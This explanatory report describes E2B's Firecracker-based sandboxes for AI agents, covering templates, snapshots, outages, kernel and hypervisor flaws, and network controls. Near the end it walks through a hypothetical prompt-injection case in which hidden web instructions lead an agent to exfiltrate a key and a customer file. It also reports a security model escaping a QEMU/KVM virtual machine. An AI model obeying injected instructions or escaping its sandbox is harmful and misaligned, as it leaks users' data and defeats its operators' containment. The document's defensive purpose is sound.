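# E2B: open-source Firecracker microVM sandboxes for running AI agents' code

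## What E2B is and the technology it builds on

E2B is an open-source platform, developed by a company of the same name, for running code that AI agents write. An agent here is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools as it goes. E2B gives each agent session its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine that runs on Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

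An agent that has to chart a sales spreadsheet writes a script that must run seconds later, before anybody has read it. Most other software is written, tested and perhaps reviewed by people before it reaches a server. A faulty script can delete files or exhaust the machine's memory. A malicious one, which a model may produce after reading hostile instructions on a web page, can look for passwords or attack other machines. If either ran on a developer's own server, it could reach the server's data. E2B argues that containers and conventional virtual machines suit software defined ahead of time, while agents need a machine that starts quickly, keeps its state through long tasks and stays isolated from its host. This is a vendor's argument, and it is stronger on speed and convenience than on isolation, which conventional virtual machines already provide.

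A developer uses E2B through a software development kit (SDK), a library for Python or JavaScript that sends requests to E2B's servers. Once the developer has installed it and set an access key, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
from e2b import Sandbox

sandbox = Sandbox.create()
result = sandbox.commands.run("python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'")
print(result.stdout)
sandbox.kill()
```

`Sandbox.create()` starts a sandbox and returns a handle to it. `commands.run()` runs a shell command in the sandbox and waits for it to finish, `result.stdout` holds the printed output (here, the number 4), and `kill()` shuts the sandbox down. In a real product, a language model writes the command, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose its next command. E2B supplies the machine that runs the commands, while the developer supplies the prompts, the agent framework and the model, which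 runs elsewhere. Each new sandbox starts from a template, a snapshot with the operating system and packages already installed. A developer can also pause a sandbox instead of shutting it down, and E2B keeps it until someone kills it.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, devices and processes. To open a file or send data over the network, a program makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. Code that exploits a kernel bug can gain control of the whole machine.

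A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, which Linux creates using features of its kernel. All containers on a machine share that kernel. No second operating system has to boot, so containers start fast and waste little memory. However, code in a container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that containers enforce security by denying access to some of the kernel's functions. Blocking more system calls makes a container safer but reduces the number of programs that work in it.

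A virtual machine has its own kernel. The physical or cloud machine it runs on is the host, and the system inside the virtual machine is the guest. The host runs the guest using two pieces of software, KVM and a virtual machine monitor (VMM). KVM, part of the Linux kernel since 2007, uses special features of Intel, AMD and other processors to run guest code directly on the chip in a restricted mode. The VMM is an ordinary program that creates the virtual machine through KVM, gives it memory and imitates a computer's devices.

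The guest's disk is virtual, so when the guest reads from it, the processor leaves guest mode and returns control to KVM, which passes the request to the VMM. The VMM reads the data from a file on the host, places it in the guest's memory and lets the guest continue. Ordinary computation doesn't need these steps, so guest code can run at close to normal speed. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) points out that the host also cannot see the guest's processes, unlike those in a container.

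The most common VMM for KVM is QEMU, which can emulate a wide range of hardware and has more than 1.4 million lines of code. A microVM is a virtual machine whose VMM emulates very few devices, so it starts fast and uses little memory. "Micro" describes the VMM rather than the guest. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a blog post from a company in the same business, notes that a 10 GB Ubuntu system under Firecracker still counts as a microVM. The guest has the same hardware boundary around it as any other KVM virtual machine.

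### Firecracker

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service it launched in 2014 that runs customers' short programs, called functions, on demand. At first, Lambda gave each customer separate virtual machines and ran that customer's functions in containers inside them. This kept customers apart but used server capacity inefficiently. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the AWS team's paper on the design, describes the accepted choice as between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. The team considered neither acceptable for a public cloud.

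A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. Agache and colleagues measured QEMU's memory overhead at 131 MB per virtual machine, so the overhead of 8,000 machines would fill the server by itself. They measured Firecracker's overhead at 3 MB, or about 24 GB for the same 8,000 machines.

AWS reached that number mostly by leaving things out. The developers started with crosvm, an existing open-source VMM, and removed more than half of its code, according to their conference slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020). About 50,000 lines remain, 96% fewer than in QEMU. They are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that cause security holes. Firecracker has no BIOS, the firmware that starts an ordinary PC, and at launch it didn't support graphics, accelerators or direct access to the host's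 hardware.

Firecracker emulates very little hardware for a guest. AWS's *Firecracker* (2018) lists the devices available at launch as a network device, a block device (the disk), a serial console for text, a partial keyboard with just enough function to reset the machine, a timer and a clock. The usual count of five emulated devices includes a socket for traffic between host and guest but excludes the timer and clock. The network and disk devices follow the virtio standard, which lets the guest's kernel use drivers made for virtual hardware, so the VMM need not reproduce the quirks of a real network card. Omitting other devices also leaves less code for an attacker inside the guest to probe for bugs.

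Each microVM runs in its own Firecracker process on the host. Once started, the process waits for instructions on a local connection. Another program, which at E2B is the company's own orchestrator, then sends it the number of processors, the amount of memory, and the locations of a Linux kernel and a disk image, followed by the command to start the microVM.

Firecracker also has a companion program, the jailer, which limits the damage if guest code breaks out of the virtual machine and takes over the Firecracker process. According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020), the jailer starts with elevated rights and uses them to set resource limits and confine the process to one part of the file system. It then gives up those rights and hands over to Firecracker, which runs as an unprivileged process. A filter restricts Firecracker to a short list of system calls. An attacker who took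 over the process would still have to break through the host's kernel and would have few ways to do it. The jailer is optional, and AWS's introductory examples start Firecracker without it.

Nearly every description of Firecracker repeats three figures published by AWS. *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, from 2018, gives a boot time under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead under 5 MiB per microVM. The boot time applies to a particular rented physical server and the default microVM, which has one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory. Amazon Science adds that one server can create up to 150 microVMs per second. The 2020 paper reports similar boot times of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including request handling. These are all AWS's own numbers for a small guest with a minimal kernel. They don't measure E2B's performance, because an E2B sandbox contains a fuller Linux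 system and starts from a snapshot.

The minimal design had drawbacks. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker reached about 13,000 disk operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. AWS also stated that it favoured "transient or stateless workloads" over long-running ones. E2B's sessions are often neither transient nor stateless, since an agent may work for hours on files it needs to keep. E2B relies on snapshots to support these sessions, but AWS's 2020 slides still listed snapshots as a future opportunity.

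### From an agent to the machine under it

Vasek Mlejnsky and Tomas Valenta, two Czech friends, founded E2B in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *E2B shares its vision of sandboxed, cloud environments for every AI agent* (2025) gives the company's legal name as FoundryLabs Inc. E2B's team works from San Francisco and Prague. Before E2B, the pair ran DevBook, a tool that let programmers try out software inside the software's online documentation. DevBook already ran visitors' code in sandboxes.

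Mlejnsky described E2B's origins in Latent Space's *Why Every Agent needs Open Source Cloud Sandboxes*, a 2025 podcast whose hosts had both invested in the company. In March 2023, burned out and seeing no growth, the founders took about two weeks off to experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wanted to automate the chore of connecting payments, email and analytics to a server for each new project. Their agent fetched a code repository, wrote code, started the server and tested the result, all inside the old DevBook sandbox. A demonstration on Twitter drew about half a million views after Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared it. The founders published the code under the name E2B, for "English to bits". Within days they dropped the agent to concentrate on the sandbox, because they thought agents would need a place to run code much as a developer needs a laptop.

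E2B took longer to find a product people would pay for. It first planned to host and monitor entire agents, but this attracted people who wanted finished apps, which the models of 2023 could rarely deliver. It succeeded with a code interpreter, in which a model analyses data and draws charts by running Python. Models at the time wrote code in fragments that relied on variables from earlier fragments, so the Code Interpreter SDK, from spring 2024, keeps the program's state between runs, as a Jupyter notebook does. The desktop version, a sandbox with a graphical screen, sat in the company's public code for about six months because no model could operate it. E2B launched it in beta in October 2024, when Anthropic introduced a model that could use a mouse and keyboard.

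E2B raised about $2.5 million in September 2023 in a round led by the venture firm Kaya VC. AIN's *Czech startup E2B raises $11.5M in seed funding to build cloud infrastructure* (2024) reported the next round, led by Decibel Partners. In July 2025, E2B announced a Series A led by Insight Partners in *We Raised $21M to Give Fortune 100 Cloud for AI Agents*, bringing its total funding to about $35 million.

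The growth figures come from E2B itself. It counted 40,000 sandboxes in March 2024, and Mlejnsky put the March 2025 figure at around 15 million. The running total passed one billion on June 3, 2026 and two billion in October, which implies an average of at least 200 million a month over that summer. It has since passed three billion. These figures count sandbox starts, and one automated test run can start thousands of sandboxes that each live for seconds, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people or firms depend on E2B. The company's claim that 94 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, have "signed up" is even weaker evidence, because a company can have an account without a contract. Its statement that over 100,000 teams have run at least one sandbox is more informative. Outside registries also count downloads of the SDKs, and E2B's *Built in the open* cites about 14 million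 in 30 days from the two main ones, though automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

### What is open and what the company sells

E2B publishes its SDKs, command-line tool, runtime and control plane under Apache-2.0, a licence that allows anyone to use, change and resell the code. Firecracker has the same licence. The control plane assigns sandboxes to machines, and the data plane is the machines that run them. Because the software for both is public, a security team can read the code that isolates its agents, and a customer can keep running the system if the company fails or raises its prices.

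Users can host E2B themselves on AWS or Google Cloud, with scripts that set up the whole system in their own account. A smaller package, E2B Embed, runs everything on a single Linux machine with KVM. Mlejnsky told VentureBeat in 2025 that a company building a comparable system would need five to ten infrastructure engineers for six to twelve months, at a cost of at least half a million dollars. He was making a sales pitch, but it does show that customers pay E2B to operate the system, since the code is free.

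E2B runs its main service, E2B Cloud, on Google Cloud. Customers with stricter data rules can choose "bring your own cloud", which puts the data plane in their own AWS or Google Cloud account. According to E2B, sandbox traffic then goes straight to the customer's network, but E2B still receives control-plane requests and aggregate processor and memory usage. Under its private-cloud option, nothing leaves the customer's environment.

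## How a sandbox is built, started, paused and copied

E2B boots a machine once, ahead of time, with its packages installed and its programs running, and saves its state as a template. A new sandbox loads this saved state instead of booting. E2B uses the same mechanism to pause or copy a sandbox, but saves the state in the middle of an agent's work.

### Building a template

A developer defines a template in code:

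```python
import e2b

sales_charts = (
    e2b.Template()
    .from_image("python:3.12")
    .pip_install(["pandas", "flask"])
    .copy("app.py", ".")
    .set_start_cmd("python app.py", e2b.wait_for_port(3000))
)
e2b.Template.build(sales_charts, alias="sales-charts")
```

`from_image()` sets the starting point, a container image (a packaged set of files). The next two lines install Python packages and copy in the developer's own program. `set_start_cmd()` takes a command that should already be running in every new sandbox and a readiness check, which here passes once the program accepts connections on network port 3000. `Template.build()` sends the definition to E2B's servers, which build the template. `Sandbox.create("sales-charts")` then starts a sandbox from it.

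The build follows the order given in E2B's *How it works*:

1. E2B creates a container from the definition and extracts its files.
2. It installs and configures what a sandbox needs, runs the definition's commands and starts a sandbox.
3. It runs the start command, if there is one.
4. It waits for the sandbox to be ready. The default wait is 20 seconds with a start command and zero without one, and a developer can set a check instead.
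5. It takes a snapshot of the running sandbox. This snapshot is the template.

E2B uses the container only as a source of files. Developers can reuse the many existing images for Docker, the most common container software, but E2B starts a virtual machine with its own kernel from them. During the build, E2B restarts the virtual machine before capturing the long-running program. The restart clears out installers and other programs needed only for set-up, and leaves the memory compact.

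A template keeps the kernel version that was current when it was built, so the developer has to rebuild it to get a newer kernel. The template also fixes the version of envd, the E2B program that runs commands and handles files inside each sandbox.

Developers have been able to define templates in code since October 2025. Before that, they wrote a Dockerfile (the usual file of instructions for building a container image) and a configuration file, then built the template with a terminal command, mostly on their own computers. In its announcement, part of *The AI Agent Cloud* (the text edition of its website), E2B says the new builds are about twice as fast as the old ones, or up to 14 times as fast when it can reuse cached steps.

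### Why loading a snapshot is faster than booting

When Linux boots, the kernel sets up memory and devices, mounts the disk and starts background services. The developer's program can start only after this, and a Python program may take a few more seconds to load its libraries. A snapshot saves the machine after these steps are done. Firecracker writes two files, one with the guest's memory and one with the state of its processors and emulated devices. It doesn't save the disk, so the program controlling Firecracker must do that to make the snapshot complete. When the snapshot is loaded, the guest continues from the instruction where it stopped, with the developer's program already waiting for connections.

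E2B publishes two start times. It says in its documentation that a saved sandbox loads in about 80 milliseconds with all its processes running. In a September 2026 post about OpenAI's Agents API, it says that each session gets a machine that "cold-starts in under 60ms". That machine also comes from a template, so "cold" cannot mean a boot from scratch, and the two figures may well describe the same operation at different dates. E2B gives no test conditions for either. A developer will wait longer than 60 or 80 milliseconds if the request has to cross an ocean or the template is not yet on the chosen host.

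### Loading memory and disk on demand

A default E2B sandbox has 4 GiB of memory, which would take more than three seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit network link. A host therefore cannot start the sandbox in under a tenth of a second if it first fetches the whole snapshot from remote storage.

E2B keeps templates and snapshots in object storage, a cloud service for large files. E2B says the storage must support requests for part of a file, and the hosts need NBD, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a disk. When the guest reads a block, such a program can return it from the host's cache or fetch just that block from storage. E2B confirms that sandboxes read block by block when they boot from a newly saved disk, which no host has cached yet. E2B also fetches in advance the data a sandbox is likely to need when it starts.

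Memory can also load on demand. *Fast runners at scale* describes how BuildBuddy, another company that uses Firecracker, does this. BuildBuddy cuts snapshots into chunks, compresses them and keeps a list of which chunk holds which part of the memory or disk. Firecracker normally expects complete snapshot files on the host, so BuildBuddy uses userfaultfd, a Linux feature for supplying missing memory. When the guest touches a page of memory that hasn't arrived, Linux suspends the guest and notifies a separate program, which supplies the page so the guest can continue. E2B probably uses a similar method, because its orchestrator, the program that manages the microVMs on each host, also handles memory mapping and snapshots. However, E2B has confirmed on-demand loading only for the disk.

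Sandboxes from one template can also share its disk. This saves space, because even a small Linux system takes a few hundred megabytes and thousands of sandboxes would otherwise each need a copy (Scholz, 2025). Scholz's tutorial on E2B's website, *Scaling Firecracker*, uses OverlayFS, which places an empty writable layer over a read-only disk. If a sandbox changes a file, Linux first copies that file into the writable layer (copy-on-write), so the original stays unchanged for the other sandboxes.

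The tutorial is a general guide to Firecracker, but E2B's own code appears to share blocks of data rather than whole files. In notes on a March 2026 code change, ValentaTomas (2026) mentions NBD and reflinks. Reflinks let two files share stored blocks until one of the files changes.

### From an SDK call to its output

In the report's introductory example, `Sandbox.create()` sends a request with the developer's access key to E2B's API, the part of the control plane that customers reach directly. The API checks permissions and chooses a host. The orchestrator on that host prepares the memory, disk and network, and has Firecracker load the template. The API then returns the sandbox's ID to the SDK. E2B says the system can have hundreds of hosts, each with hundreds of sandboxes.

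`commands.run()` calls envd through a separate address, with the sandbox's ID and a port number in the request's headers, as specified in E2B's *Resume sandbox*. A load balancer passes the request to the client proxy, which finds the sandbox's host. On that host, the orchestrator's proxy forwards the request to the sandbox's network interface. envd is already running inside the sandbox because it was part of the snapshot. It listens on port 49983, according to the documentation of Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that has also run envd in ordinary containers. envd starts the example's Python process and sends its output back to the SDK.

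This connection stays open while a long command runs. The SDK requests a signal from the sandbox every 50 seconds, which normally keeps a silent connection alive for more than an hour. E2B notes that if the connection breaks anyway, the command keeps running and the developer can reattach to it by its process ID.

These services use several data stores. PostgreSQL, a conventional database, holds users, teams and their keys. Redis, which keeps its data in memory for speed, holds metadata and helps the services coordinate. Object storage holds the templates and snapshots. Loki stores logs from the sandboxes, and ClickHouse stores measurements of their activity.

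### Web requests and waking a sandbox

An agent that builds a website can show it to a user while the site is still inside the sandbox. `sandbox.get_host(3000)` returns a public address for port 3000. A browser's request to this address passes through the load balancer, the client proxy and the orchestrator's proxy, then reaches the agent's web server on that port.

The user may come back an hour later, when the sandbox is no longer running. A developer can prepare for this when creating it:

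```python
sandbox = Sandbox.create(
    timeout=600,
    lifecycle={"on_timeout": "pause", "auto_resume": True},
)
```

This sandbox pauses after ten minutes. When a request arrives for it, E2B restores the saved memory and disk, and the web server responds as if it had never stopped. SDK calls such as reading a file or running a command also wake it. According to E2B's *Auto-resume on request*, the woken sandbox gets its original timeout again, or five minutes if the original was shorter, then pauses again. Any web request counts as activity, so a bot visiting a public address can also wake a sandbox.

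Both settings are off by default. Without them, E2B permanently destroys a sandbox, including its files and running programs, when its timeout expires. This happens after five minutes unless the developer sets a different timeout. The default suits a quick calculation, but a developer with a longer task needs to change it before the agent produces anything worth keeping.

### Two kinds of pause

A full pause saves both memory and disk, so a program paused in the middle of a calculation resumes where it stopped, with its variables intact. Clients outside the sandbox lose their connections and have to reconnect. E2B estimates that pausing takes about 4 seconds per GiB of memory, or about 16 seconds for a default sandbox, and that resuming takes about one second.

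Resuming is therefore much slower than starting from a template. This is probably because the guest's memory is fragmented and fuller after a period of work, which makes it harder to predict which parts the host should fetch first. E2B describes this effect in its comparison of templates with snapshots of running sandboxes.

A filesystem-only pause saves the disk and discards the memory. The snapshot is smaller and faster to take, but the guest has to boot when it resumes. Running programs and unsaved variables are lost, and someone has to restart any service that the template doesn't start automatically. A web request can't wake such a sandbox, because there is no running server to restore. The reboot can, however, bring a long-lived sandbox up on a newer version of envd.

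| Operation | What survives | Time, according to E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a template | The template's disk, memory and programs | About 80 ms, or under 60 ms |
| Resume after a full pause | Disk, memory and programs | About 1 second |
| Resume after a filesystem-only pause | Disk only | Several seconds |

A full pause can fail if the host is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. Under rules that E2B is introducing region by region, the sandbox then keeps running and the SDK reports an error, so the developer can try again. When a timeout triggers the pause, E2B retries for about two minutes and saves only the disk if the pause still fails. The company says this fallback never happens under normal conditions, but an agent that writes important results to disk loses less if it does.

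E2B doesn't charge for computing time while a sandbox is paused. Developers can now have paused sandboxes expire after a set time, between one hour and 100 years.

### Copying a running sandbox

E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a single call that takes one snapshot of a running sandbox and starts up to 100 new sandboxes from it. Each new sandbox starts with the files, programs and variables the original had at that moment, but has its own ID and timeout. Later changes in one sandbox don't affect the others. For example, an agent that has spent ten minutes installing packages and loading data can try several fixes for a failing test, all from the same point.

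The original sandbox pauses while E2B takes the snapshot, and its open connections drop. The pause is longer if the sandbox has written a lot to disk since its last snapshot, but it doesn't grow with the number of copies. If some copies fail to start, the call returns the successful ones and an error for each failure, so the program has to check what it received.

A developer who doesn't need the copies immediately can create a named snapshot and start sandboxes from it later. If an agent's changes break a program, the developer can also start a new sandbox from a snapshot taken before those changes. Neither method copies or reverses anything outside the sandbox, so returning to an older snapshot won't unsend an email or restore rows the agent deleted from a company database.

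### What depends on the control plane

A microVM runs on its own host, but nobody can use it without the services that route requests to it. This dependence was clear in an outage on January 13, 2026, which Valenta (2026), in *Postmortem*, traced to a new version of the orchestrator that E2B was rolling out.

E2B uses Nomad to place its services on machines and Consul to route traffic among them. The rollout made a Nomad fault more likely, in which services compete for the same network ports. Nomad kept rejecting its own placement plans, and the repeated attempts loaded the processors, memory and disks of the control-plane servers, which began to fail their health checks and restart. Too few servers stayed up long enough to form the majority needed to elect a leader. Without a leader, Nomad could not place services and Consul could not route traffic.

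At 4:31 p.m. Pacific time, requests to manage sandboxes started going wrong on one host. Users noticed before E2B, which then stopped placing sandboxes on that host and looked for a fault there while the other hosts worked normally. By 5:02, several more hosts were failing. From 5:12 to 5:35, new sandboxes failed to start and existing ones malfunctioned. E2B added servers, rebooted the failed ones and redeployed its services, and everything worked again by 5:46. Templates and paused sandboxes were unaffected. E2B announced closer monitoring and safer rollouts, and said it would work on letting another region take over when one fails.

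A second outage, on June 24, 2026, had a simpler cause, an outdated database password. E2B (2026) reported that it had changed its production database password on June 4 but had not updated the configuration files from which it rebuilds its systems. A routine update then restored the old password, and all the API servers restarted at once and could not connect to the database. For 29 minutes, nobody could create a sandbox or open the dashboard. E2B did not list running sandboxes among the affected services, which is consistent with commands reaching envd by a separate route that bypasses the API. The January failure was worse for work in progress because it also broke the routing.

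### Who runs each part

The deployment options differ in who has to prevent and repair such failures:

| Option | Control plane | Data plane |
|---|---|---|
| E2B Cloud | E2B | E2B, on Google Cloud |
| Bring your own cloud (BYOC) | E2B | E2B, in the customer's AWS or Google Cloud account |
| E2B Embed | The user, on a single machine | The user, on the same machine |
| Full self-hosting | The user | The user |

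With BYOC (bring your own cloud), sandboxes run in the customer's cloud account. The customer also owns the storage, and snapshots and logs stay in the account. E2B still sets up, monitors and operates the cluster. It also runs the control plane, so a failure of E2B's API can still stop a BYOC customer from starting sandboxes.

E2B Embed removes that dependence, but it runs on one machine, so everything stops if that machine fails. Full self-hosting spreads the system over many machines, but the user's own engineers have to keep Nomad, the databases and the proxies working. The installation is substantial even before it has any customers. An earlier version of E2B's instructions for Google Cloud asked for an allowance of at least 24 processors and 2,500 GB of solid-state storage, plus an internet domain and an external PostgreSQL database.

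E2B is still developing its private-cloud option, in which its control plane would also run inside the customer's network. It intends the option for organisations whose networks have no outside connection, and is looking for customers to help design it.

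## What the isolation protects and what it leaves open

Whoever operates the machines, the same boundary separates an agent's code from the host. A container's code deals directly with the host's kernel, while an attacker who takes over an E2B sandbox's own kernel still has to break through KVM or Firecracker. A weakness therefore has different consequences depending on where it lies:

| Weak point | Code in a container | Code in an E2B sandbox |
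|---|---|---|
| The kernel that runs the code | Can expose the host and every container on it | Exposes that sandbox |
| KVM or Firecracker | Not part of the boundary | Can expose the host and every sandbox on it |
| The processor | Can leak data between containers | Can leak data between sandboxes |
| The access a developer gives the agent | Exposes whatever the agent can reach | Exposes whatever the agent can reach |

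### Copy Fail

On April 29, 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). It let a program with no special rights become root, the user with full control of a Linux system. Hyperstack's *Security advisory* (2026) lists kernel 4.14 and all later versions as affected, which covers nearly every Linux system released since 2017.

The flaw concerned the page cache, where the kernel keeps a copy of a file after a program reads it so that the next program doesn't have to wait for the disk. An error in the kernel's encryption interface let a program with permission only to read a file alter the cached copy, a few bytes at a time. Altering the cached copy of a suitable system program was enough to become root. The file on disk stayed the same, so an investigator who examined the disk would find nothing wrong.

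Because containers share the host's kernel, they share its page cache. Containers that start from the same image often share the image's files too. If one customer's container altered the cached copy of such a file, another customer's container could run the altered version.

Daytona, a competitor of E2B that runs sandboxes in containers, acknowledged this path between customers in its security advisory. It called the path theoretical and said it had no evidence of an attack. It fixed all its systems within 12 hours of the disclosure, but its customers were exposed until then.

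E2B responded the next day with *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026), which gives two reasons. Each sandbox has its own kernel, memory and page cache, so a change to a cached file stays inside that sandbox. E2B also builds its own minimal kernels for sandboxes and has never included the faulty encryption interface, because agents don't need it.

Separate kernels limit how far such an attack spreads, but they don't repair the flaw. Each Hyperstack customer also has a separate virtual machine, and the company still told customers to apply a fix to every Linux machine. E2B left the interface out of its kernels, so the attack couldn't work in its sandboxes. Outsiders can check this in the kernel configuration files that E2B publishes.

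Srnka was also promoting a product, and the post includes three questions for readers to ask providers that use containers. The argument is still sound for Copy Fail, and the case for separate kernels also applies to future flaws of this type. The case for leaving out kernel features is narrower, because any useful kernel needs code for files, memory and networking, and the next flaw may be there. Srnka discusses only the kernels inside the sandboxes. E2B's hosts also run Linux, and their kernels need patches too, although sandboxed code can't make system calls to them directly.

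### Old kernels in old templates

E2B lists Linux 6.1.158 as the kernel for templates built since November 27, 2025, and 6.1.102 for older ones. Both versions predate the disclosure of Copy Fail, so E2B's protection came from the separate kernels and the missing interface rather than a patch.

E2B can patch its hosts without involving customers. But a template's kernel stays the same until the developer rebuilds the template, and rebuilding only helps once E2B supplies a newer kernel. A sandbox that resumes from a full pause also keeps its old kernel, because the kernel is part of the saved memory.

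An outdated guest kernel mainly endangers its own sandbox. However, an attacker who becomes root in the guest can control its virtual devices more directly, and some attacks on the VMM require that control.

### Flaws in Firecracker and KVM

AWS published two security bulletins about Firecracker in early 2026. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published in April, describes a flaw in virtio PCI transport, an optional way of connecting a guest to its virtual devices. A root user in the guest could use the flaw to crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host. Running code on the host would also require further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot configurations.

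The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Firecracker's default transport doesn't have the flaw, so operators who couldn't upgrade could switch back to it, though this might slow disk and network traffic. No AWS service was affected. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw.

In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reported a flaw in the jailer, the companion program that confines Firecracker. The flaw could let a user overwrite any file on the host. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, the attacker must already be a user on the host with write access to the jailer's folders, and the jailer must run as root. Code confined to a sandbox doesn't have that access.

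AWS fixed the jailer flaw in Firecracker versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. Operators who couldn't upgrade could restrict the jailer's folders to trusted users. AWS's own services already limited access this way.

Both bulletins tell operators to patch any modified copies of Firecracker as well. This applies to E2B, which builds custom versions with its *fc-versions* tools.

KVM is part of the host's kernel, so Firecracker's small size doesn't protect against errors there. After a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, iximiuz Labs turned off nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run inside another. Its online lesson *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is currently unavailable as a result. Firecracker needs nested virtualization whenever its host is itself a virtual machine, as many rented cloud servers are.

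In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an AI model specialised in cybersecurity had escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine. When the same tester ran the model against Firecracker instead, it did not escape. That one failed attempt is modest evidence for Firecracker's isolation, since the tester thought the model might have succeeded with more time.

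### Shared processors

E2B's *Security and compliance* states that sandboxes never share a kernel, a file system or memory with another customer's sandboxes. It does not say the same about processor cores. E2B runs hundreds of sandboxes on a host, so sandboxes of different customers probably use the same cores unless E2B deliberately separates them.

Programs running on the same processor core share its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A program can sometimes time its own work to infer what another program on the core is doing, even one in a different virtual machine. The risk is greatest with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), where a core runs two instruction streams at once. These attacks are harder than stealing a badly stored password, but neither a separate kernel nor a smaller VMM prevents them.

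AWS's newest Firecracker product suggests how much computing capacity stricter separation may take up. Nitro Sandboxes, launched in November 2026, can run each of a customer's container workloads in its own microVM with its own kernel. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports a limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor and a loss of half the computing capacity on servers with SMT. That loss would be expected if AWS leaves one of each core's two instruction streams unused, a common defence against leaks between them. AWS doesn't charge extra for the feature, but a customer who loses half a server's capacity needs more servers for the same work.

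### An attack that leaves the microVM intact

The boundary keeps an agent's code away from the host and from other customers. It doesn't restrict what the agent does with files and keys the developer puts in the sandbox. E2B's *Internet access* states that every sandbox can reach the internet by default.

Suppose a developer builds an agent that compares a company's sales with its competitors' prices. The sandbox contains a file of customer orders and a key to the company's sales service, and the developer has kept the default network settings. The agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions for AI agents, a technique known as prompt injection. The model mistakes the instructions for part of its task and writes a short script that uploads the key and the customer file to the attacker's server.

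A script in the sandbox can steal a key by reading a file that the agent needs for its work and sending it out in an ordinary web request. The guest's kernel, Firecracker and the host still work as designed, and no other customer is in danger. Killing the sandbox afterwards doesn't bring the file back, and the key works until the company that owns it cancels it.

E2B's *Restricting public access* explains that an outside attacker can also reach a sandbox if they know its public address, unless the developer requires a token. This matters most for the Code Interpreter, whose server runs any code it receives on port 49999. Without a token requirement, anyone with the address can run programs in the sandbox and read its files.

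### Closing the network

E2B blocks every sandbox from opening connections to private network addresses, such as those of other machines in the same data centre. The blocked ranges include the address where many cloud servers fetch their credentials. E2B enforces this rule outside the sandbox, so even a root user inside it can't remove the rule.

The developer has to set the remaining limits:

```python
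sandbox = Sandbox.create(
    network={
        "deny_out": lambda ctx: [ctx.all_traffic],
        "allow_out": ["api.example.com"],
        "allow_public_traffic": False,
    }
)
```

`deny_out` blocks all traffic leaving the sandbox (egress). Allow rules override deny rules, so `allow_out` makes an exception for one host, which here stands in for the company's sales service. `allow_public_traffic` closes the public addresses to anyone without the sandbox's access token.

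These settings stop the agent from uploading the file directly to the attacker's server. They also stop it from opening competitors' web pages, so the developer has to fetch the pages outside the sandbox and pass in the text. The hidden instructions may still be in that text and mislead the model.

A developer can block all outbound internet traffic by setting `allow_internet_access=False`. This suits calculations on files already in the sandbox. The SDK still works, so results reach the developer's application, which could leak them if it forwards them carelessly.

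Developers can also change the rules while a sandbox is running. For example, a developer could let an agent install packages with internet access, then block that access before loading the customer file. Each update replaces all the earlier egress rules, so adding a host requires listing the existing ones again. An empty update removes every allow and deny rule the developer had set.

Rules based on host names have gaps. E2B can check names only for ordinary web traffic on ports 80 and 443, so other ports need rules based on numerical addresses. When a developer allows a host by name, E2B also allows traffic to a public name server, which translates host names into numerical addresses. A few name lookups, which can carry small amounts of data, can therefore leave the sandbox.

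Large storage and content delivery services put many customers behind the same machines, so allowing a sandbox to reach one host may also let it reach others. For stricter control, E2B recommends dedicated addresses or the developer's own proxy (a server that forwards and checks traffic). The proxy option is in private beta.

Data can also leave through an allowed destination. If the agent may use a code-hosting site, for example, hidden instructions could cause it to upload the customer file to an attacker's account there. The firewall would allow the upload because the host is permitted. Only the site's own permissions, or a proxy that examines the requests, can distinguish the attacker's account from a legitimate one.

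A blocked connection can look successful from inside the sandbox, because E2B's firewall accepts the connection before checking whether the destination is allowed. Developers testing their firewall rules should therefore look for a reply from the destination server itself.

The access token controls requests coming into the sandbox and has no effect on what the agent sends out. Requests to the sandbox's public address fail without it. The Code Interpreter SDK sends the token automatically, but a browser doesn't, so a developer who wants to show users a website from the sandbox needs a server in between to add it. When creating the sandbox, the developer must choose whether to require the token, and can't change this setting later.

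### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

A secret is safest if it never enters the sandbox. E2B can store a secret outside the sandbox, and the developer links it to a host. Whenever the sandbox makes an HTTPS request to that host, an egress proxy adds the secret's current value. This feature is in public beta.

In the example, the agent could no longer leak the key, because the sandbox would contain no copy of it. It could still leak the customer file unless the developer also restricted outbound traffic. Hidden instructions could also make the agent use the key without seeing it, for instance to delete records in the sales service. A read-only key would prevent such deletions.

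The list of hosts for a secret needs as much care as the secret itself, because E2B accepts patterns as broad as `*.com`. With that pattern, the proxy would add the real key to requests for any .com site the sandbox is allowed to contact, including an attacker's. Listing an exact host name avoids this.

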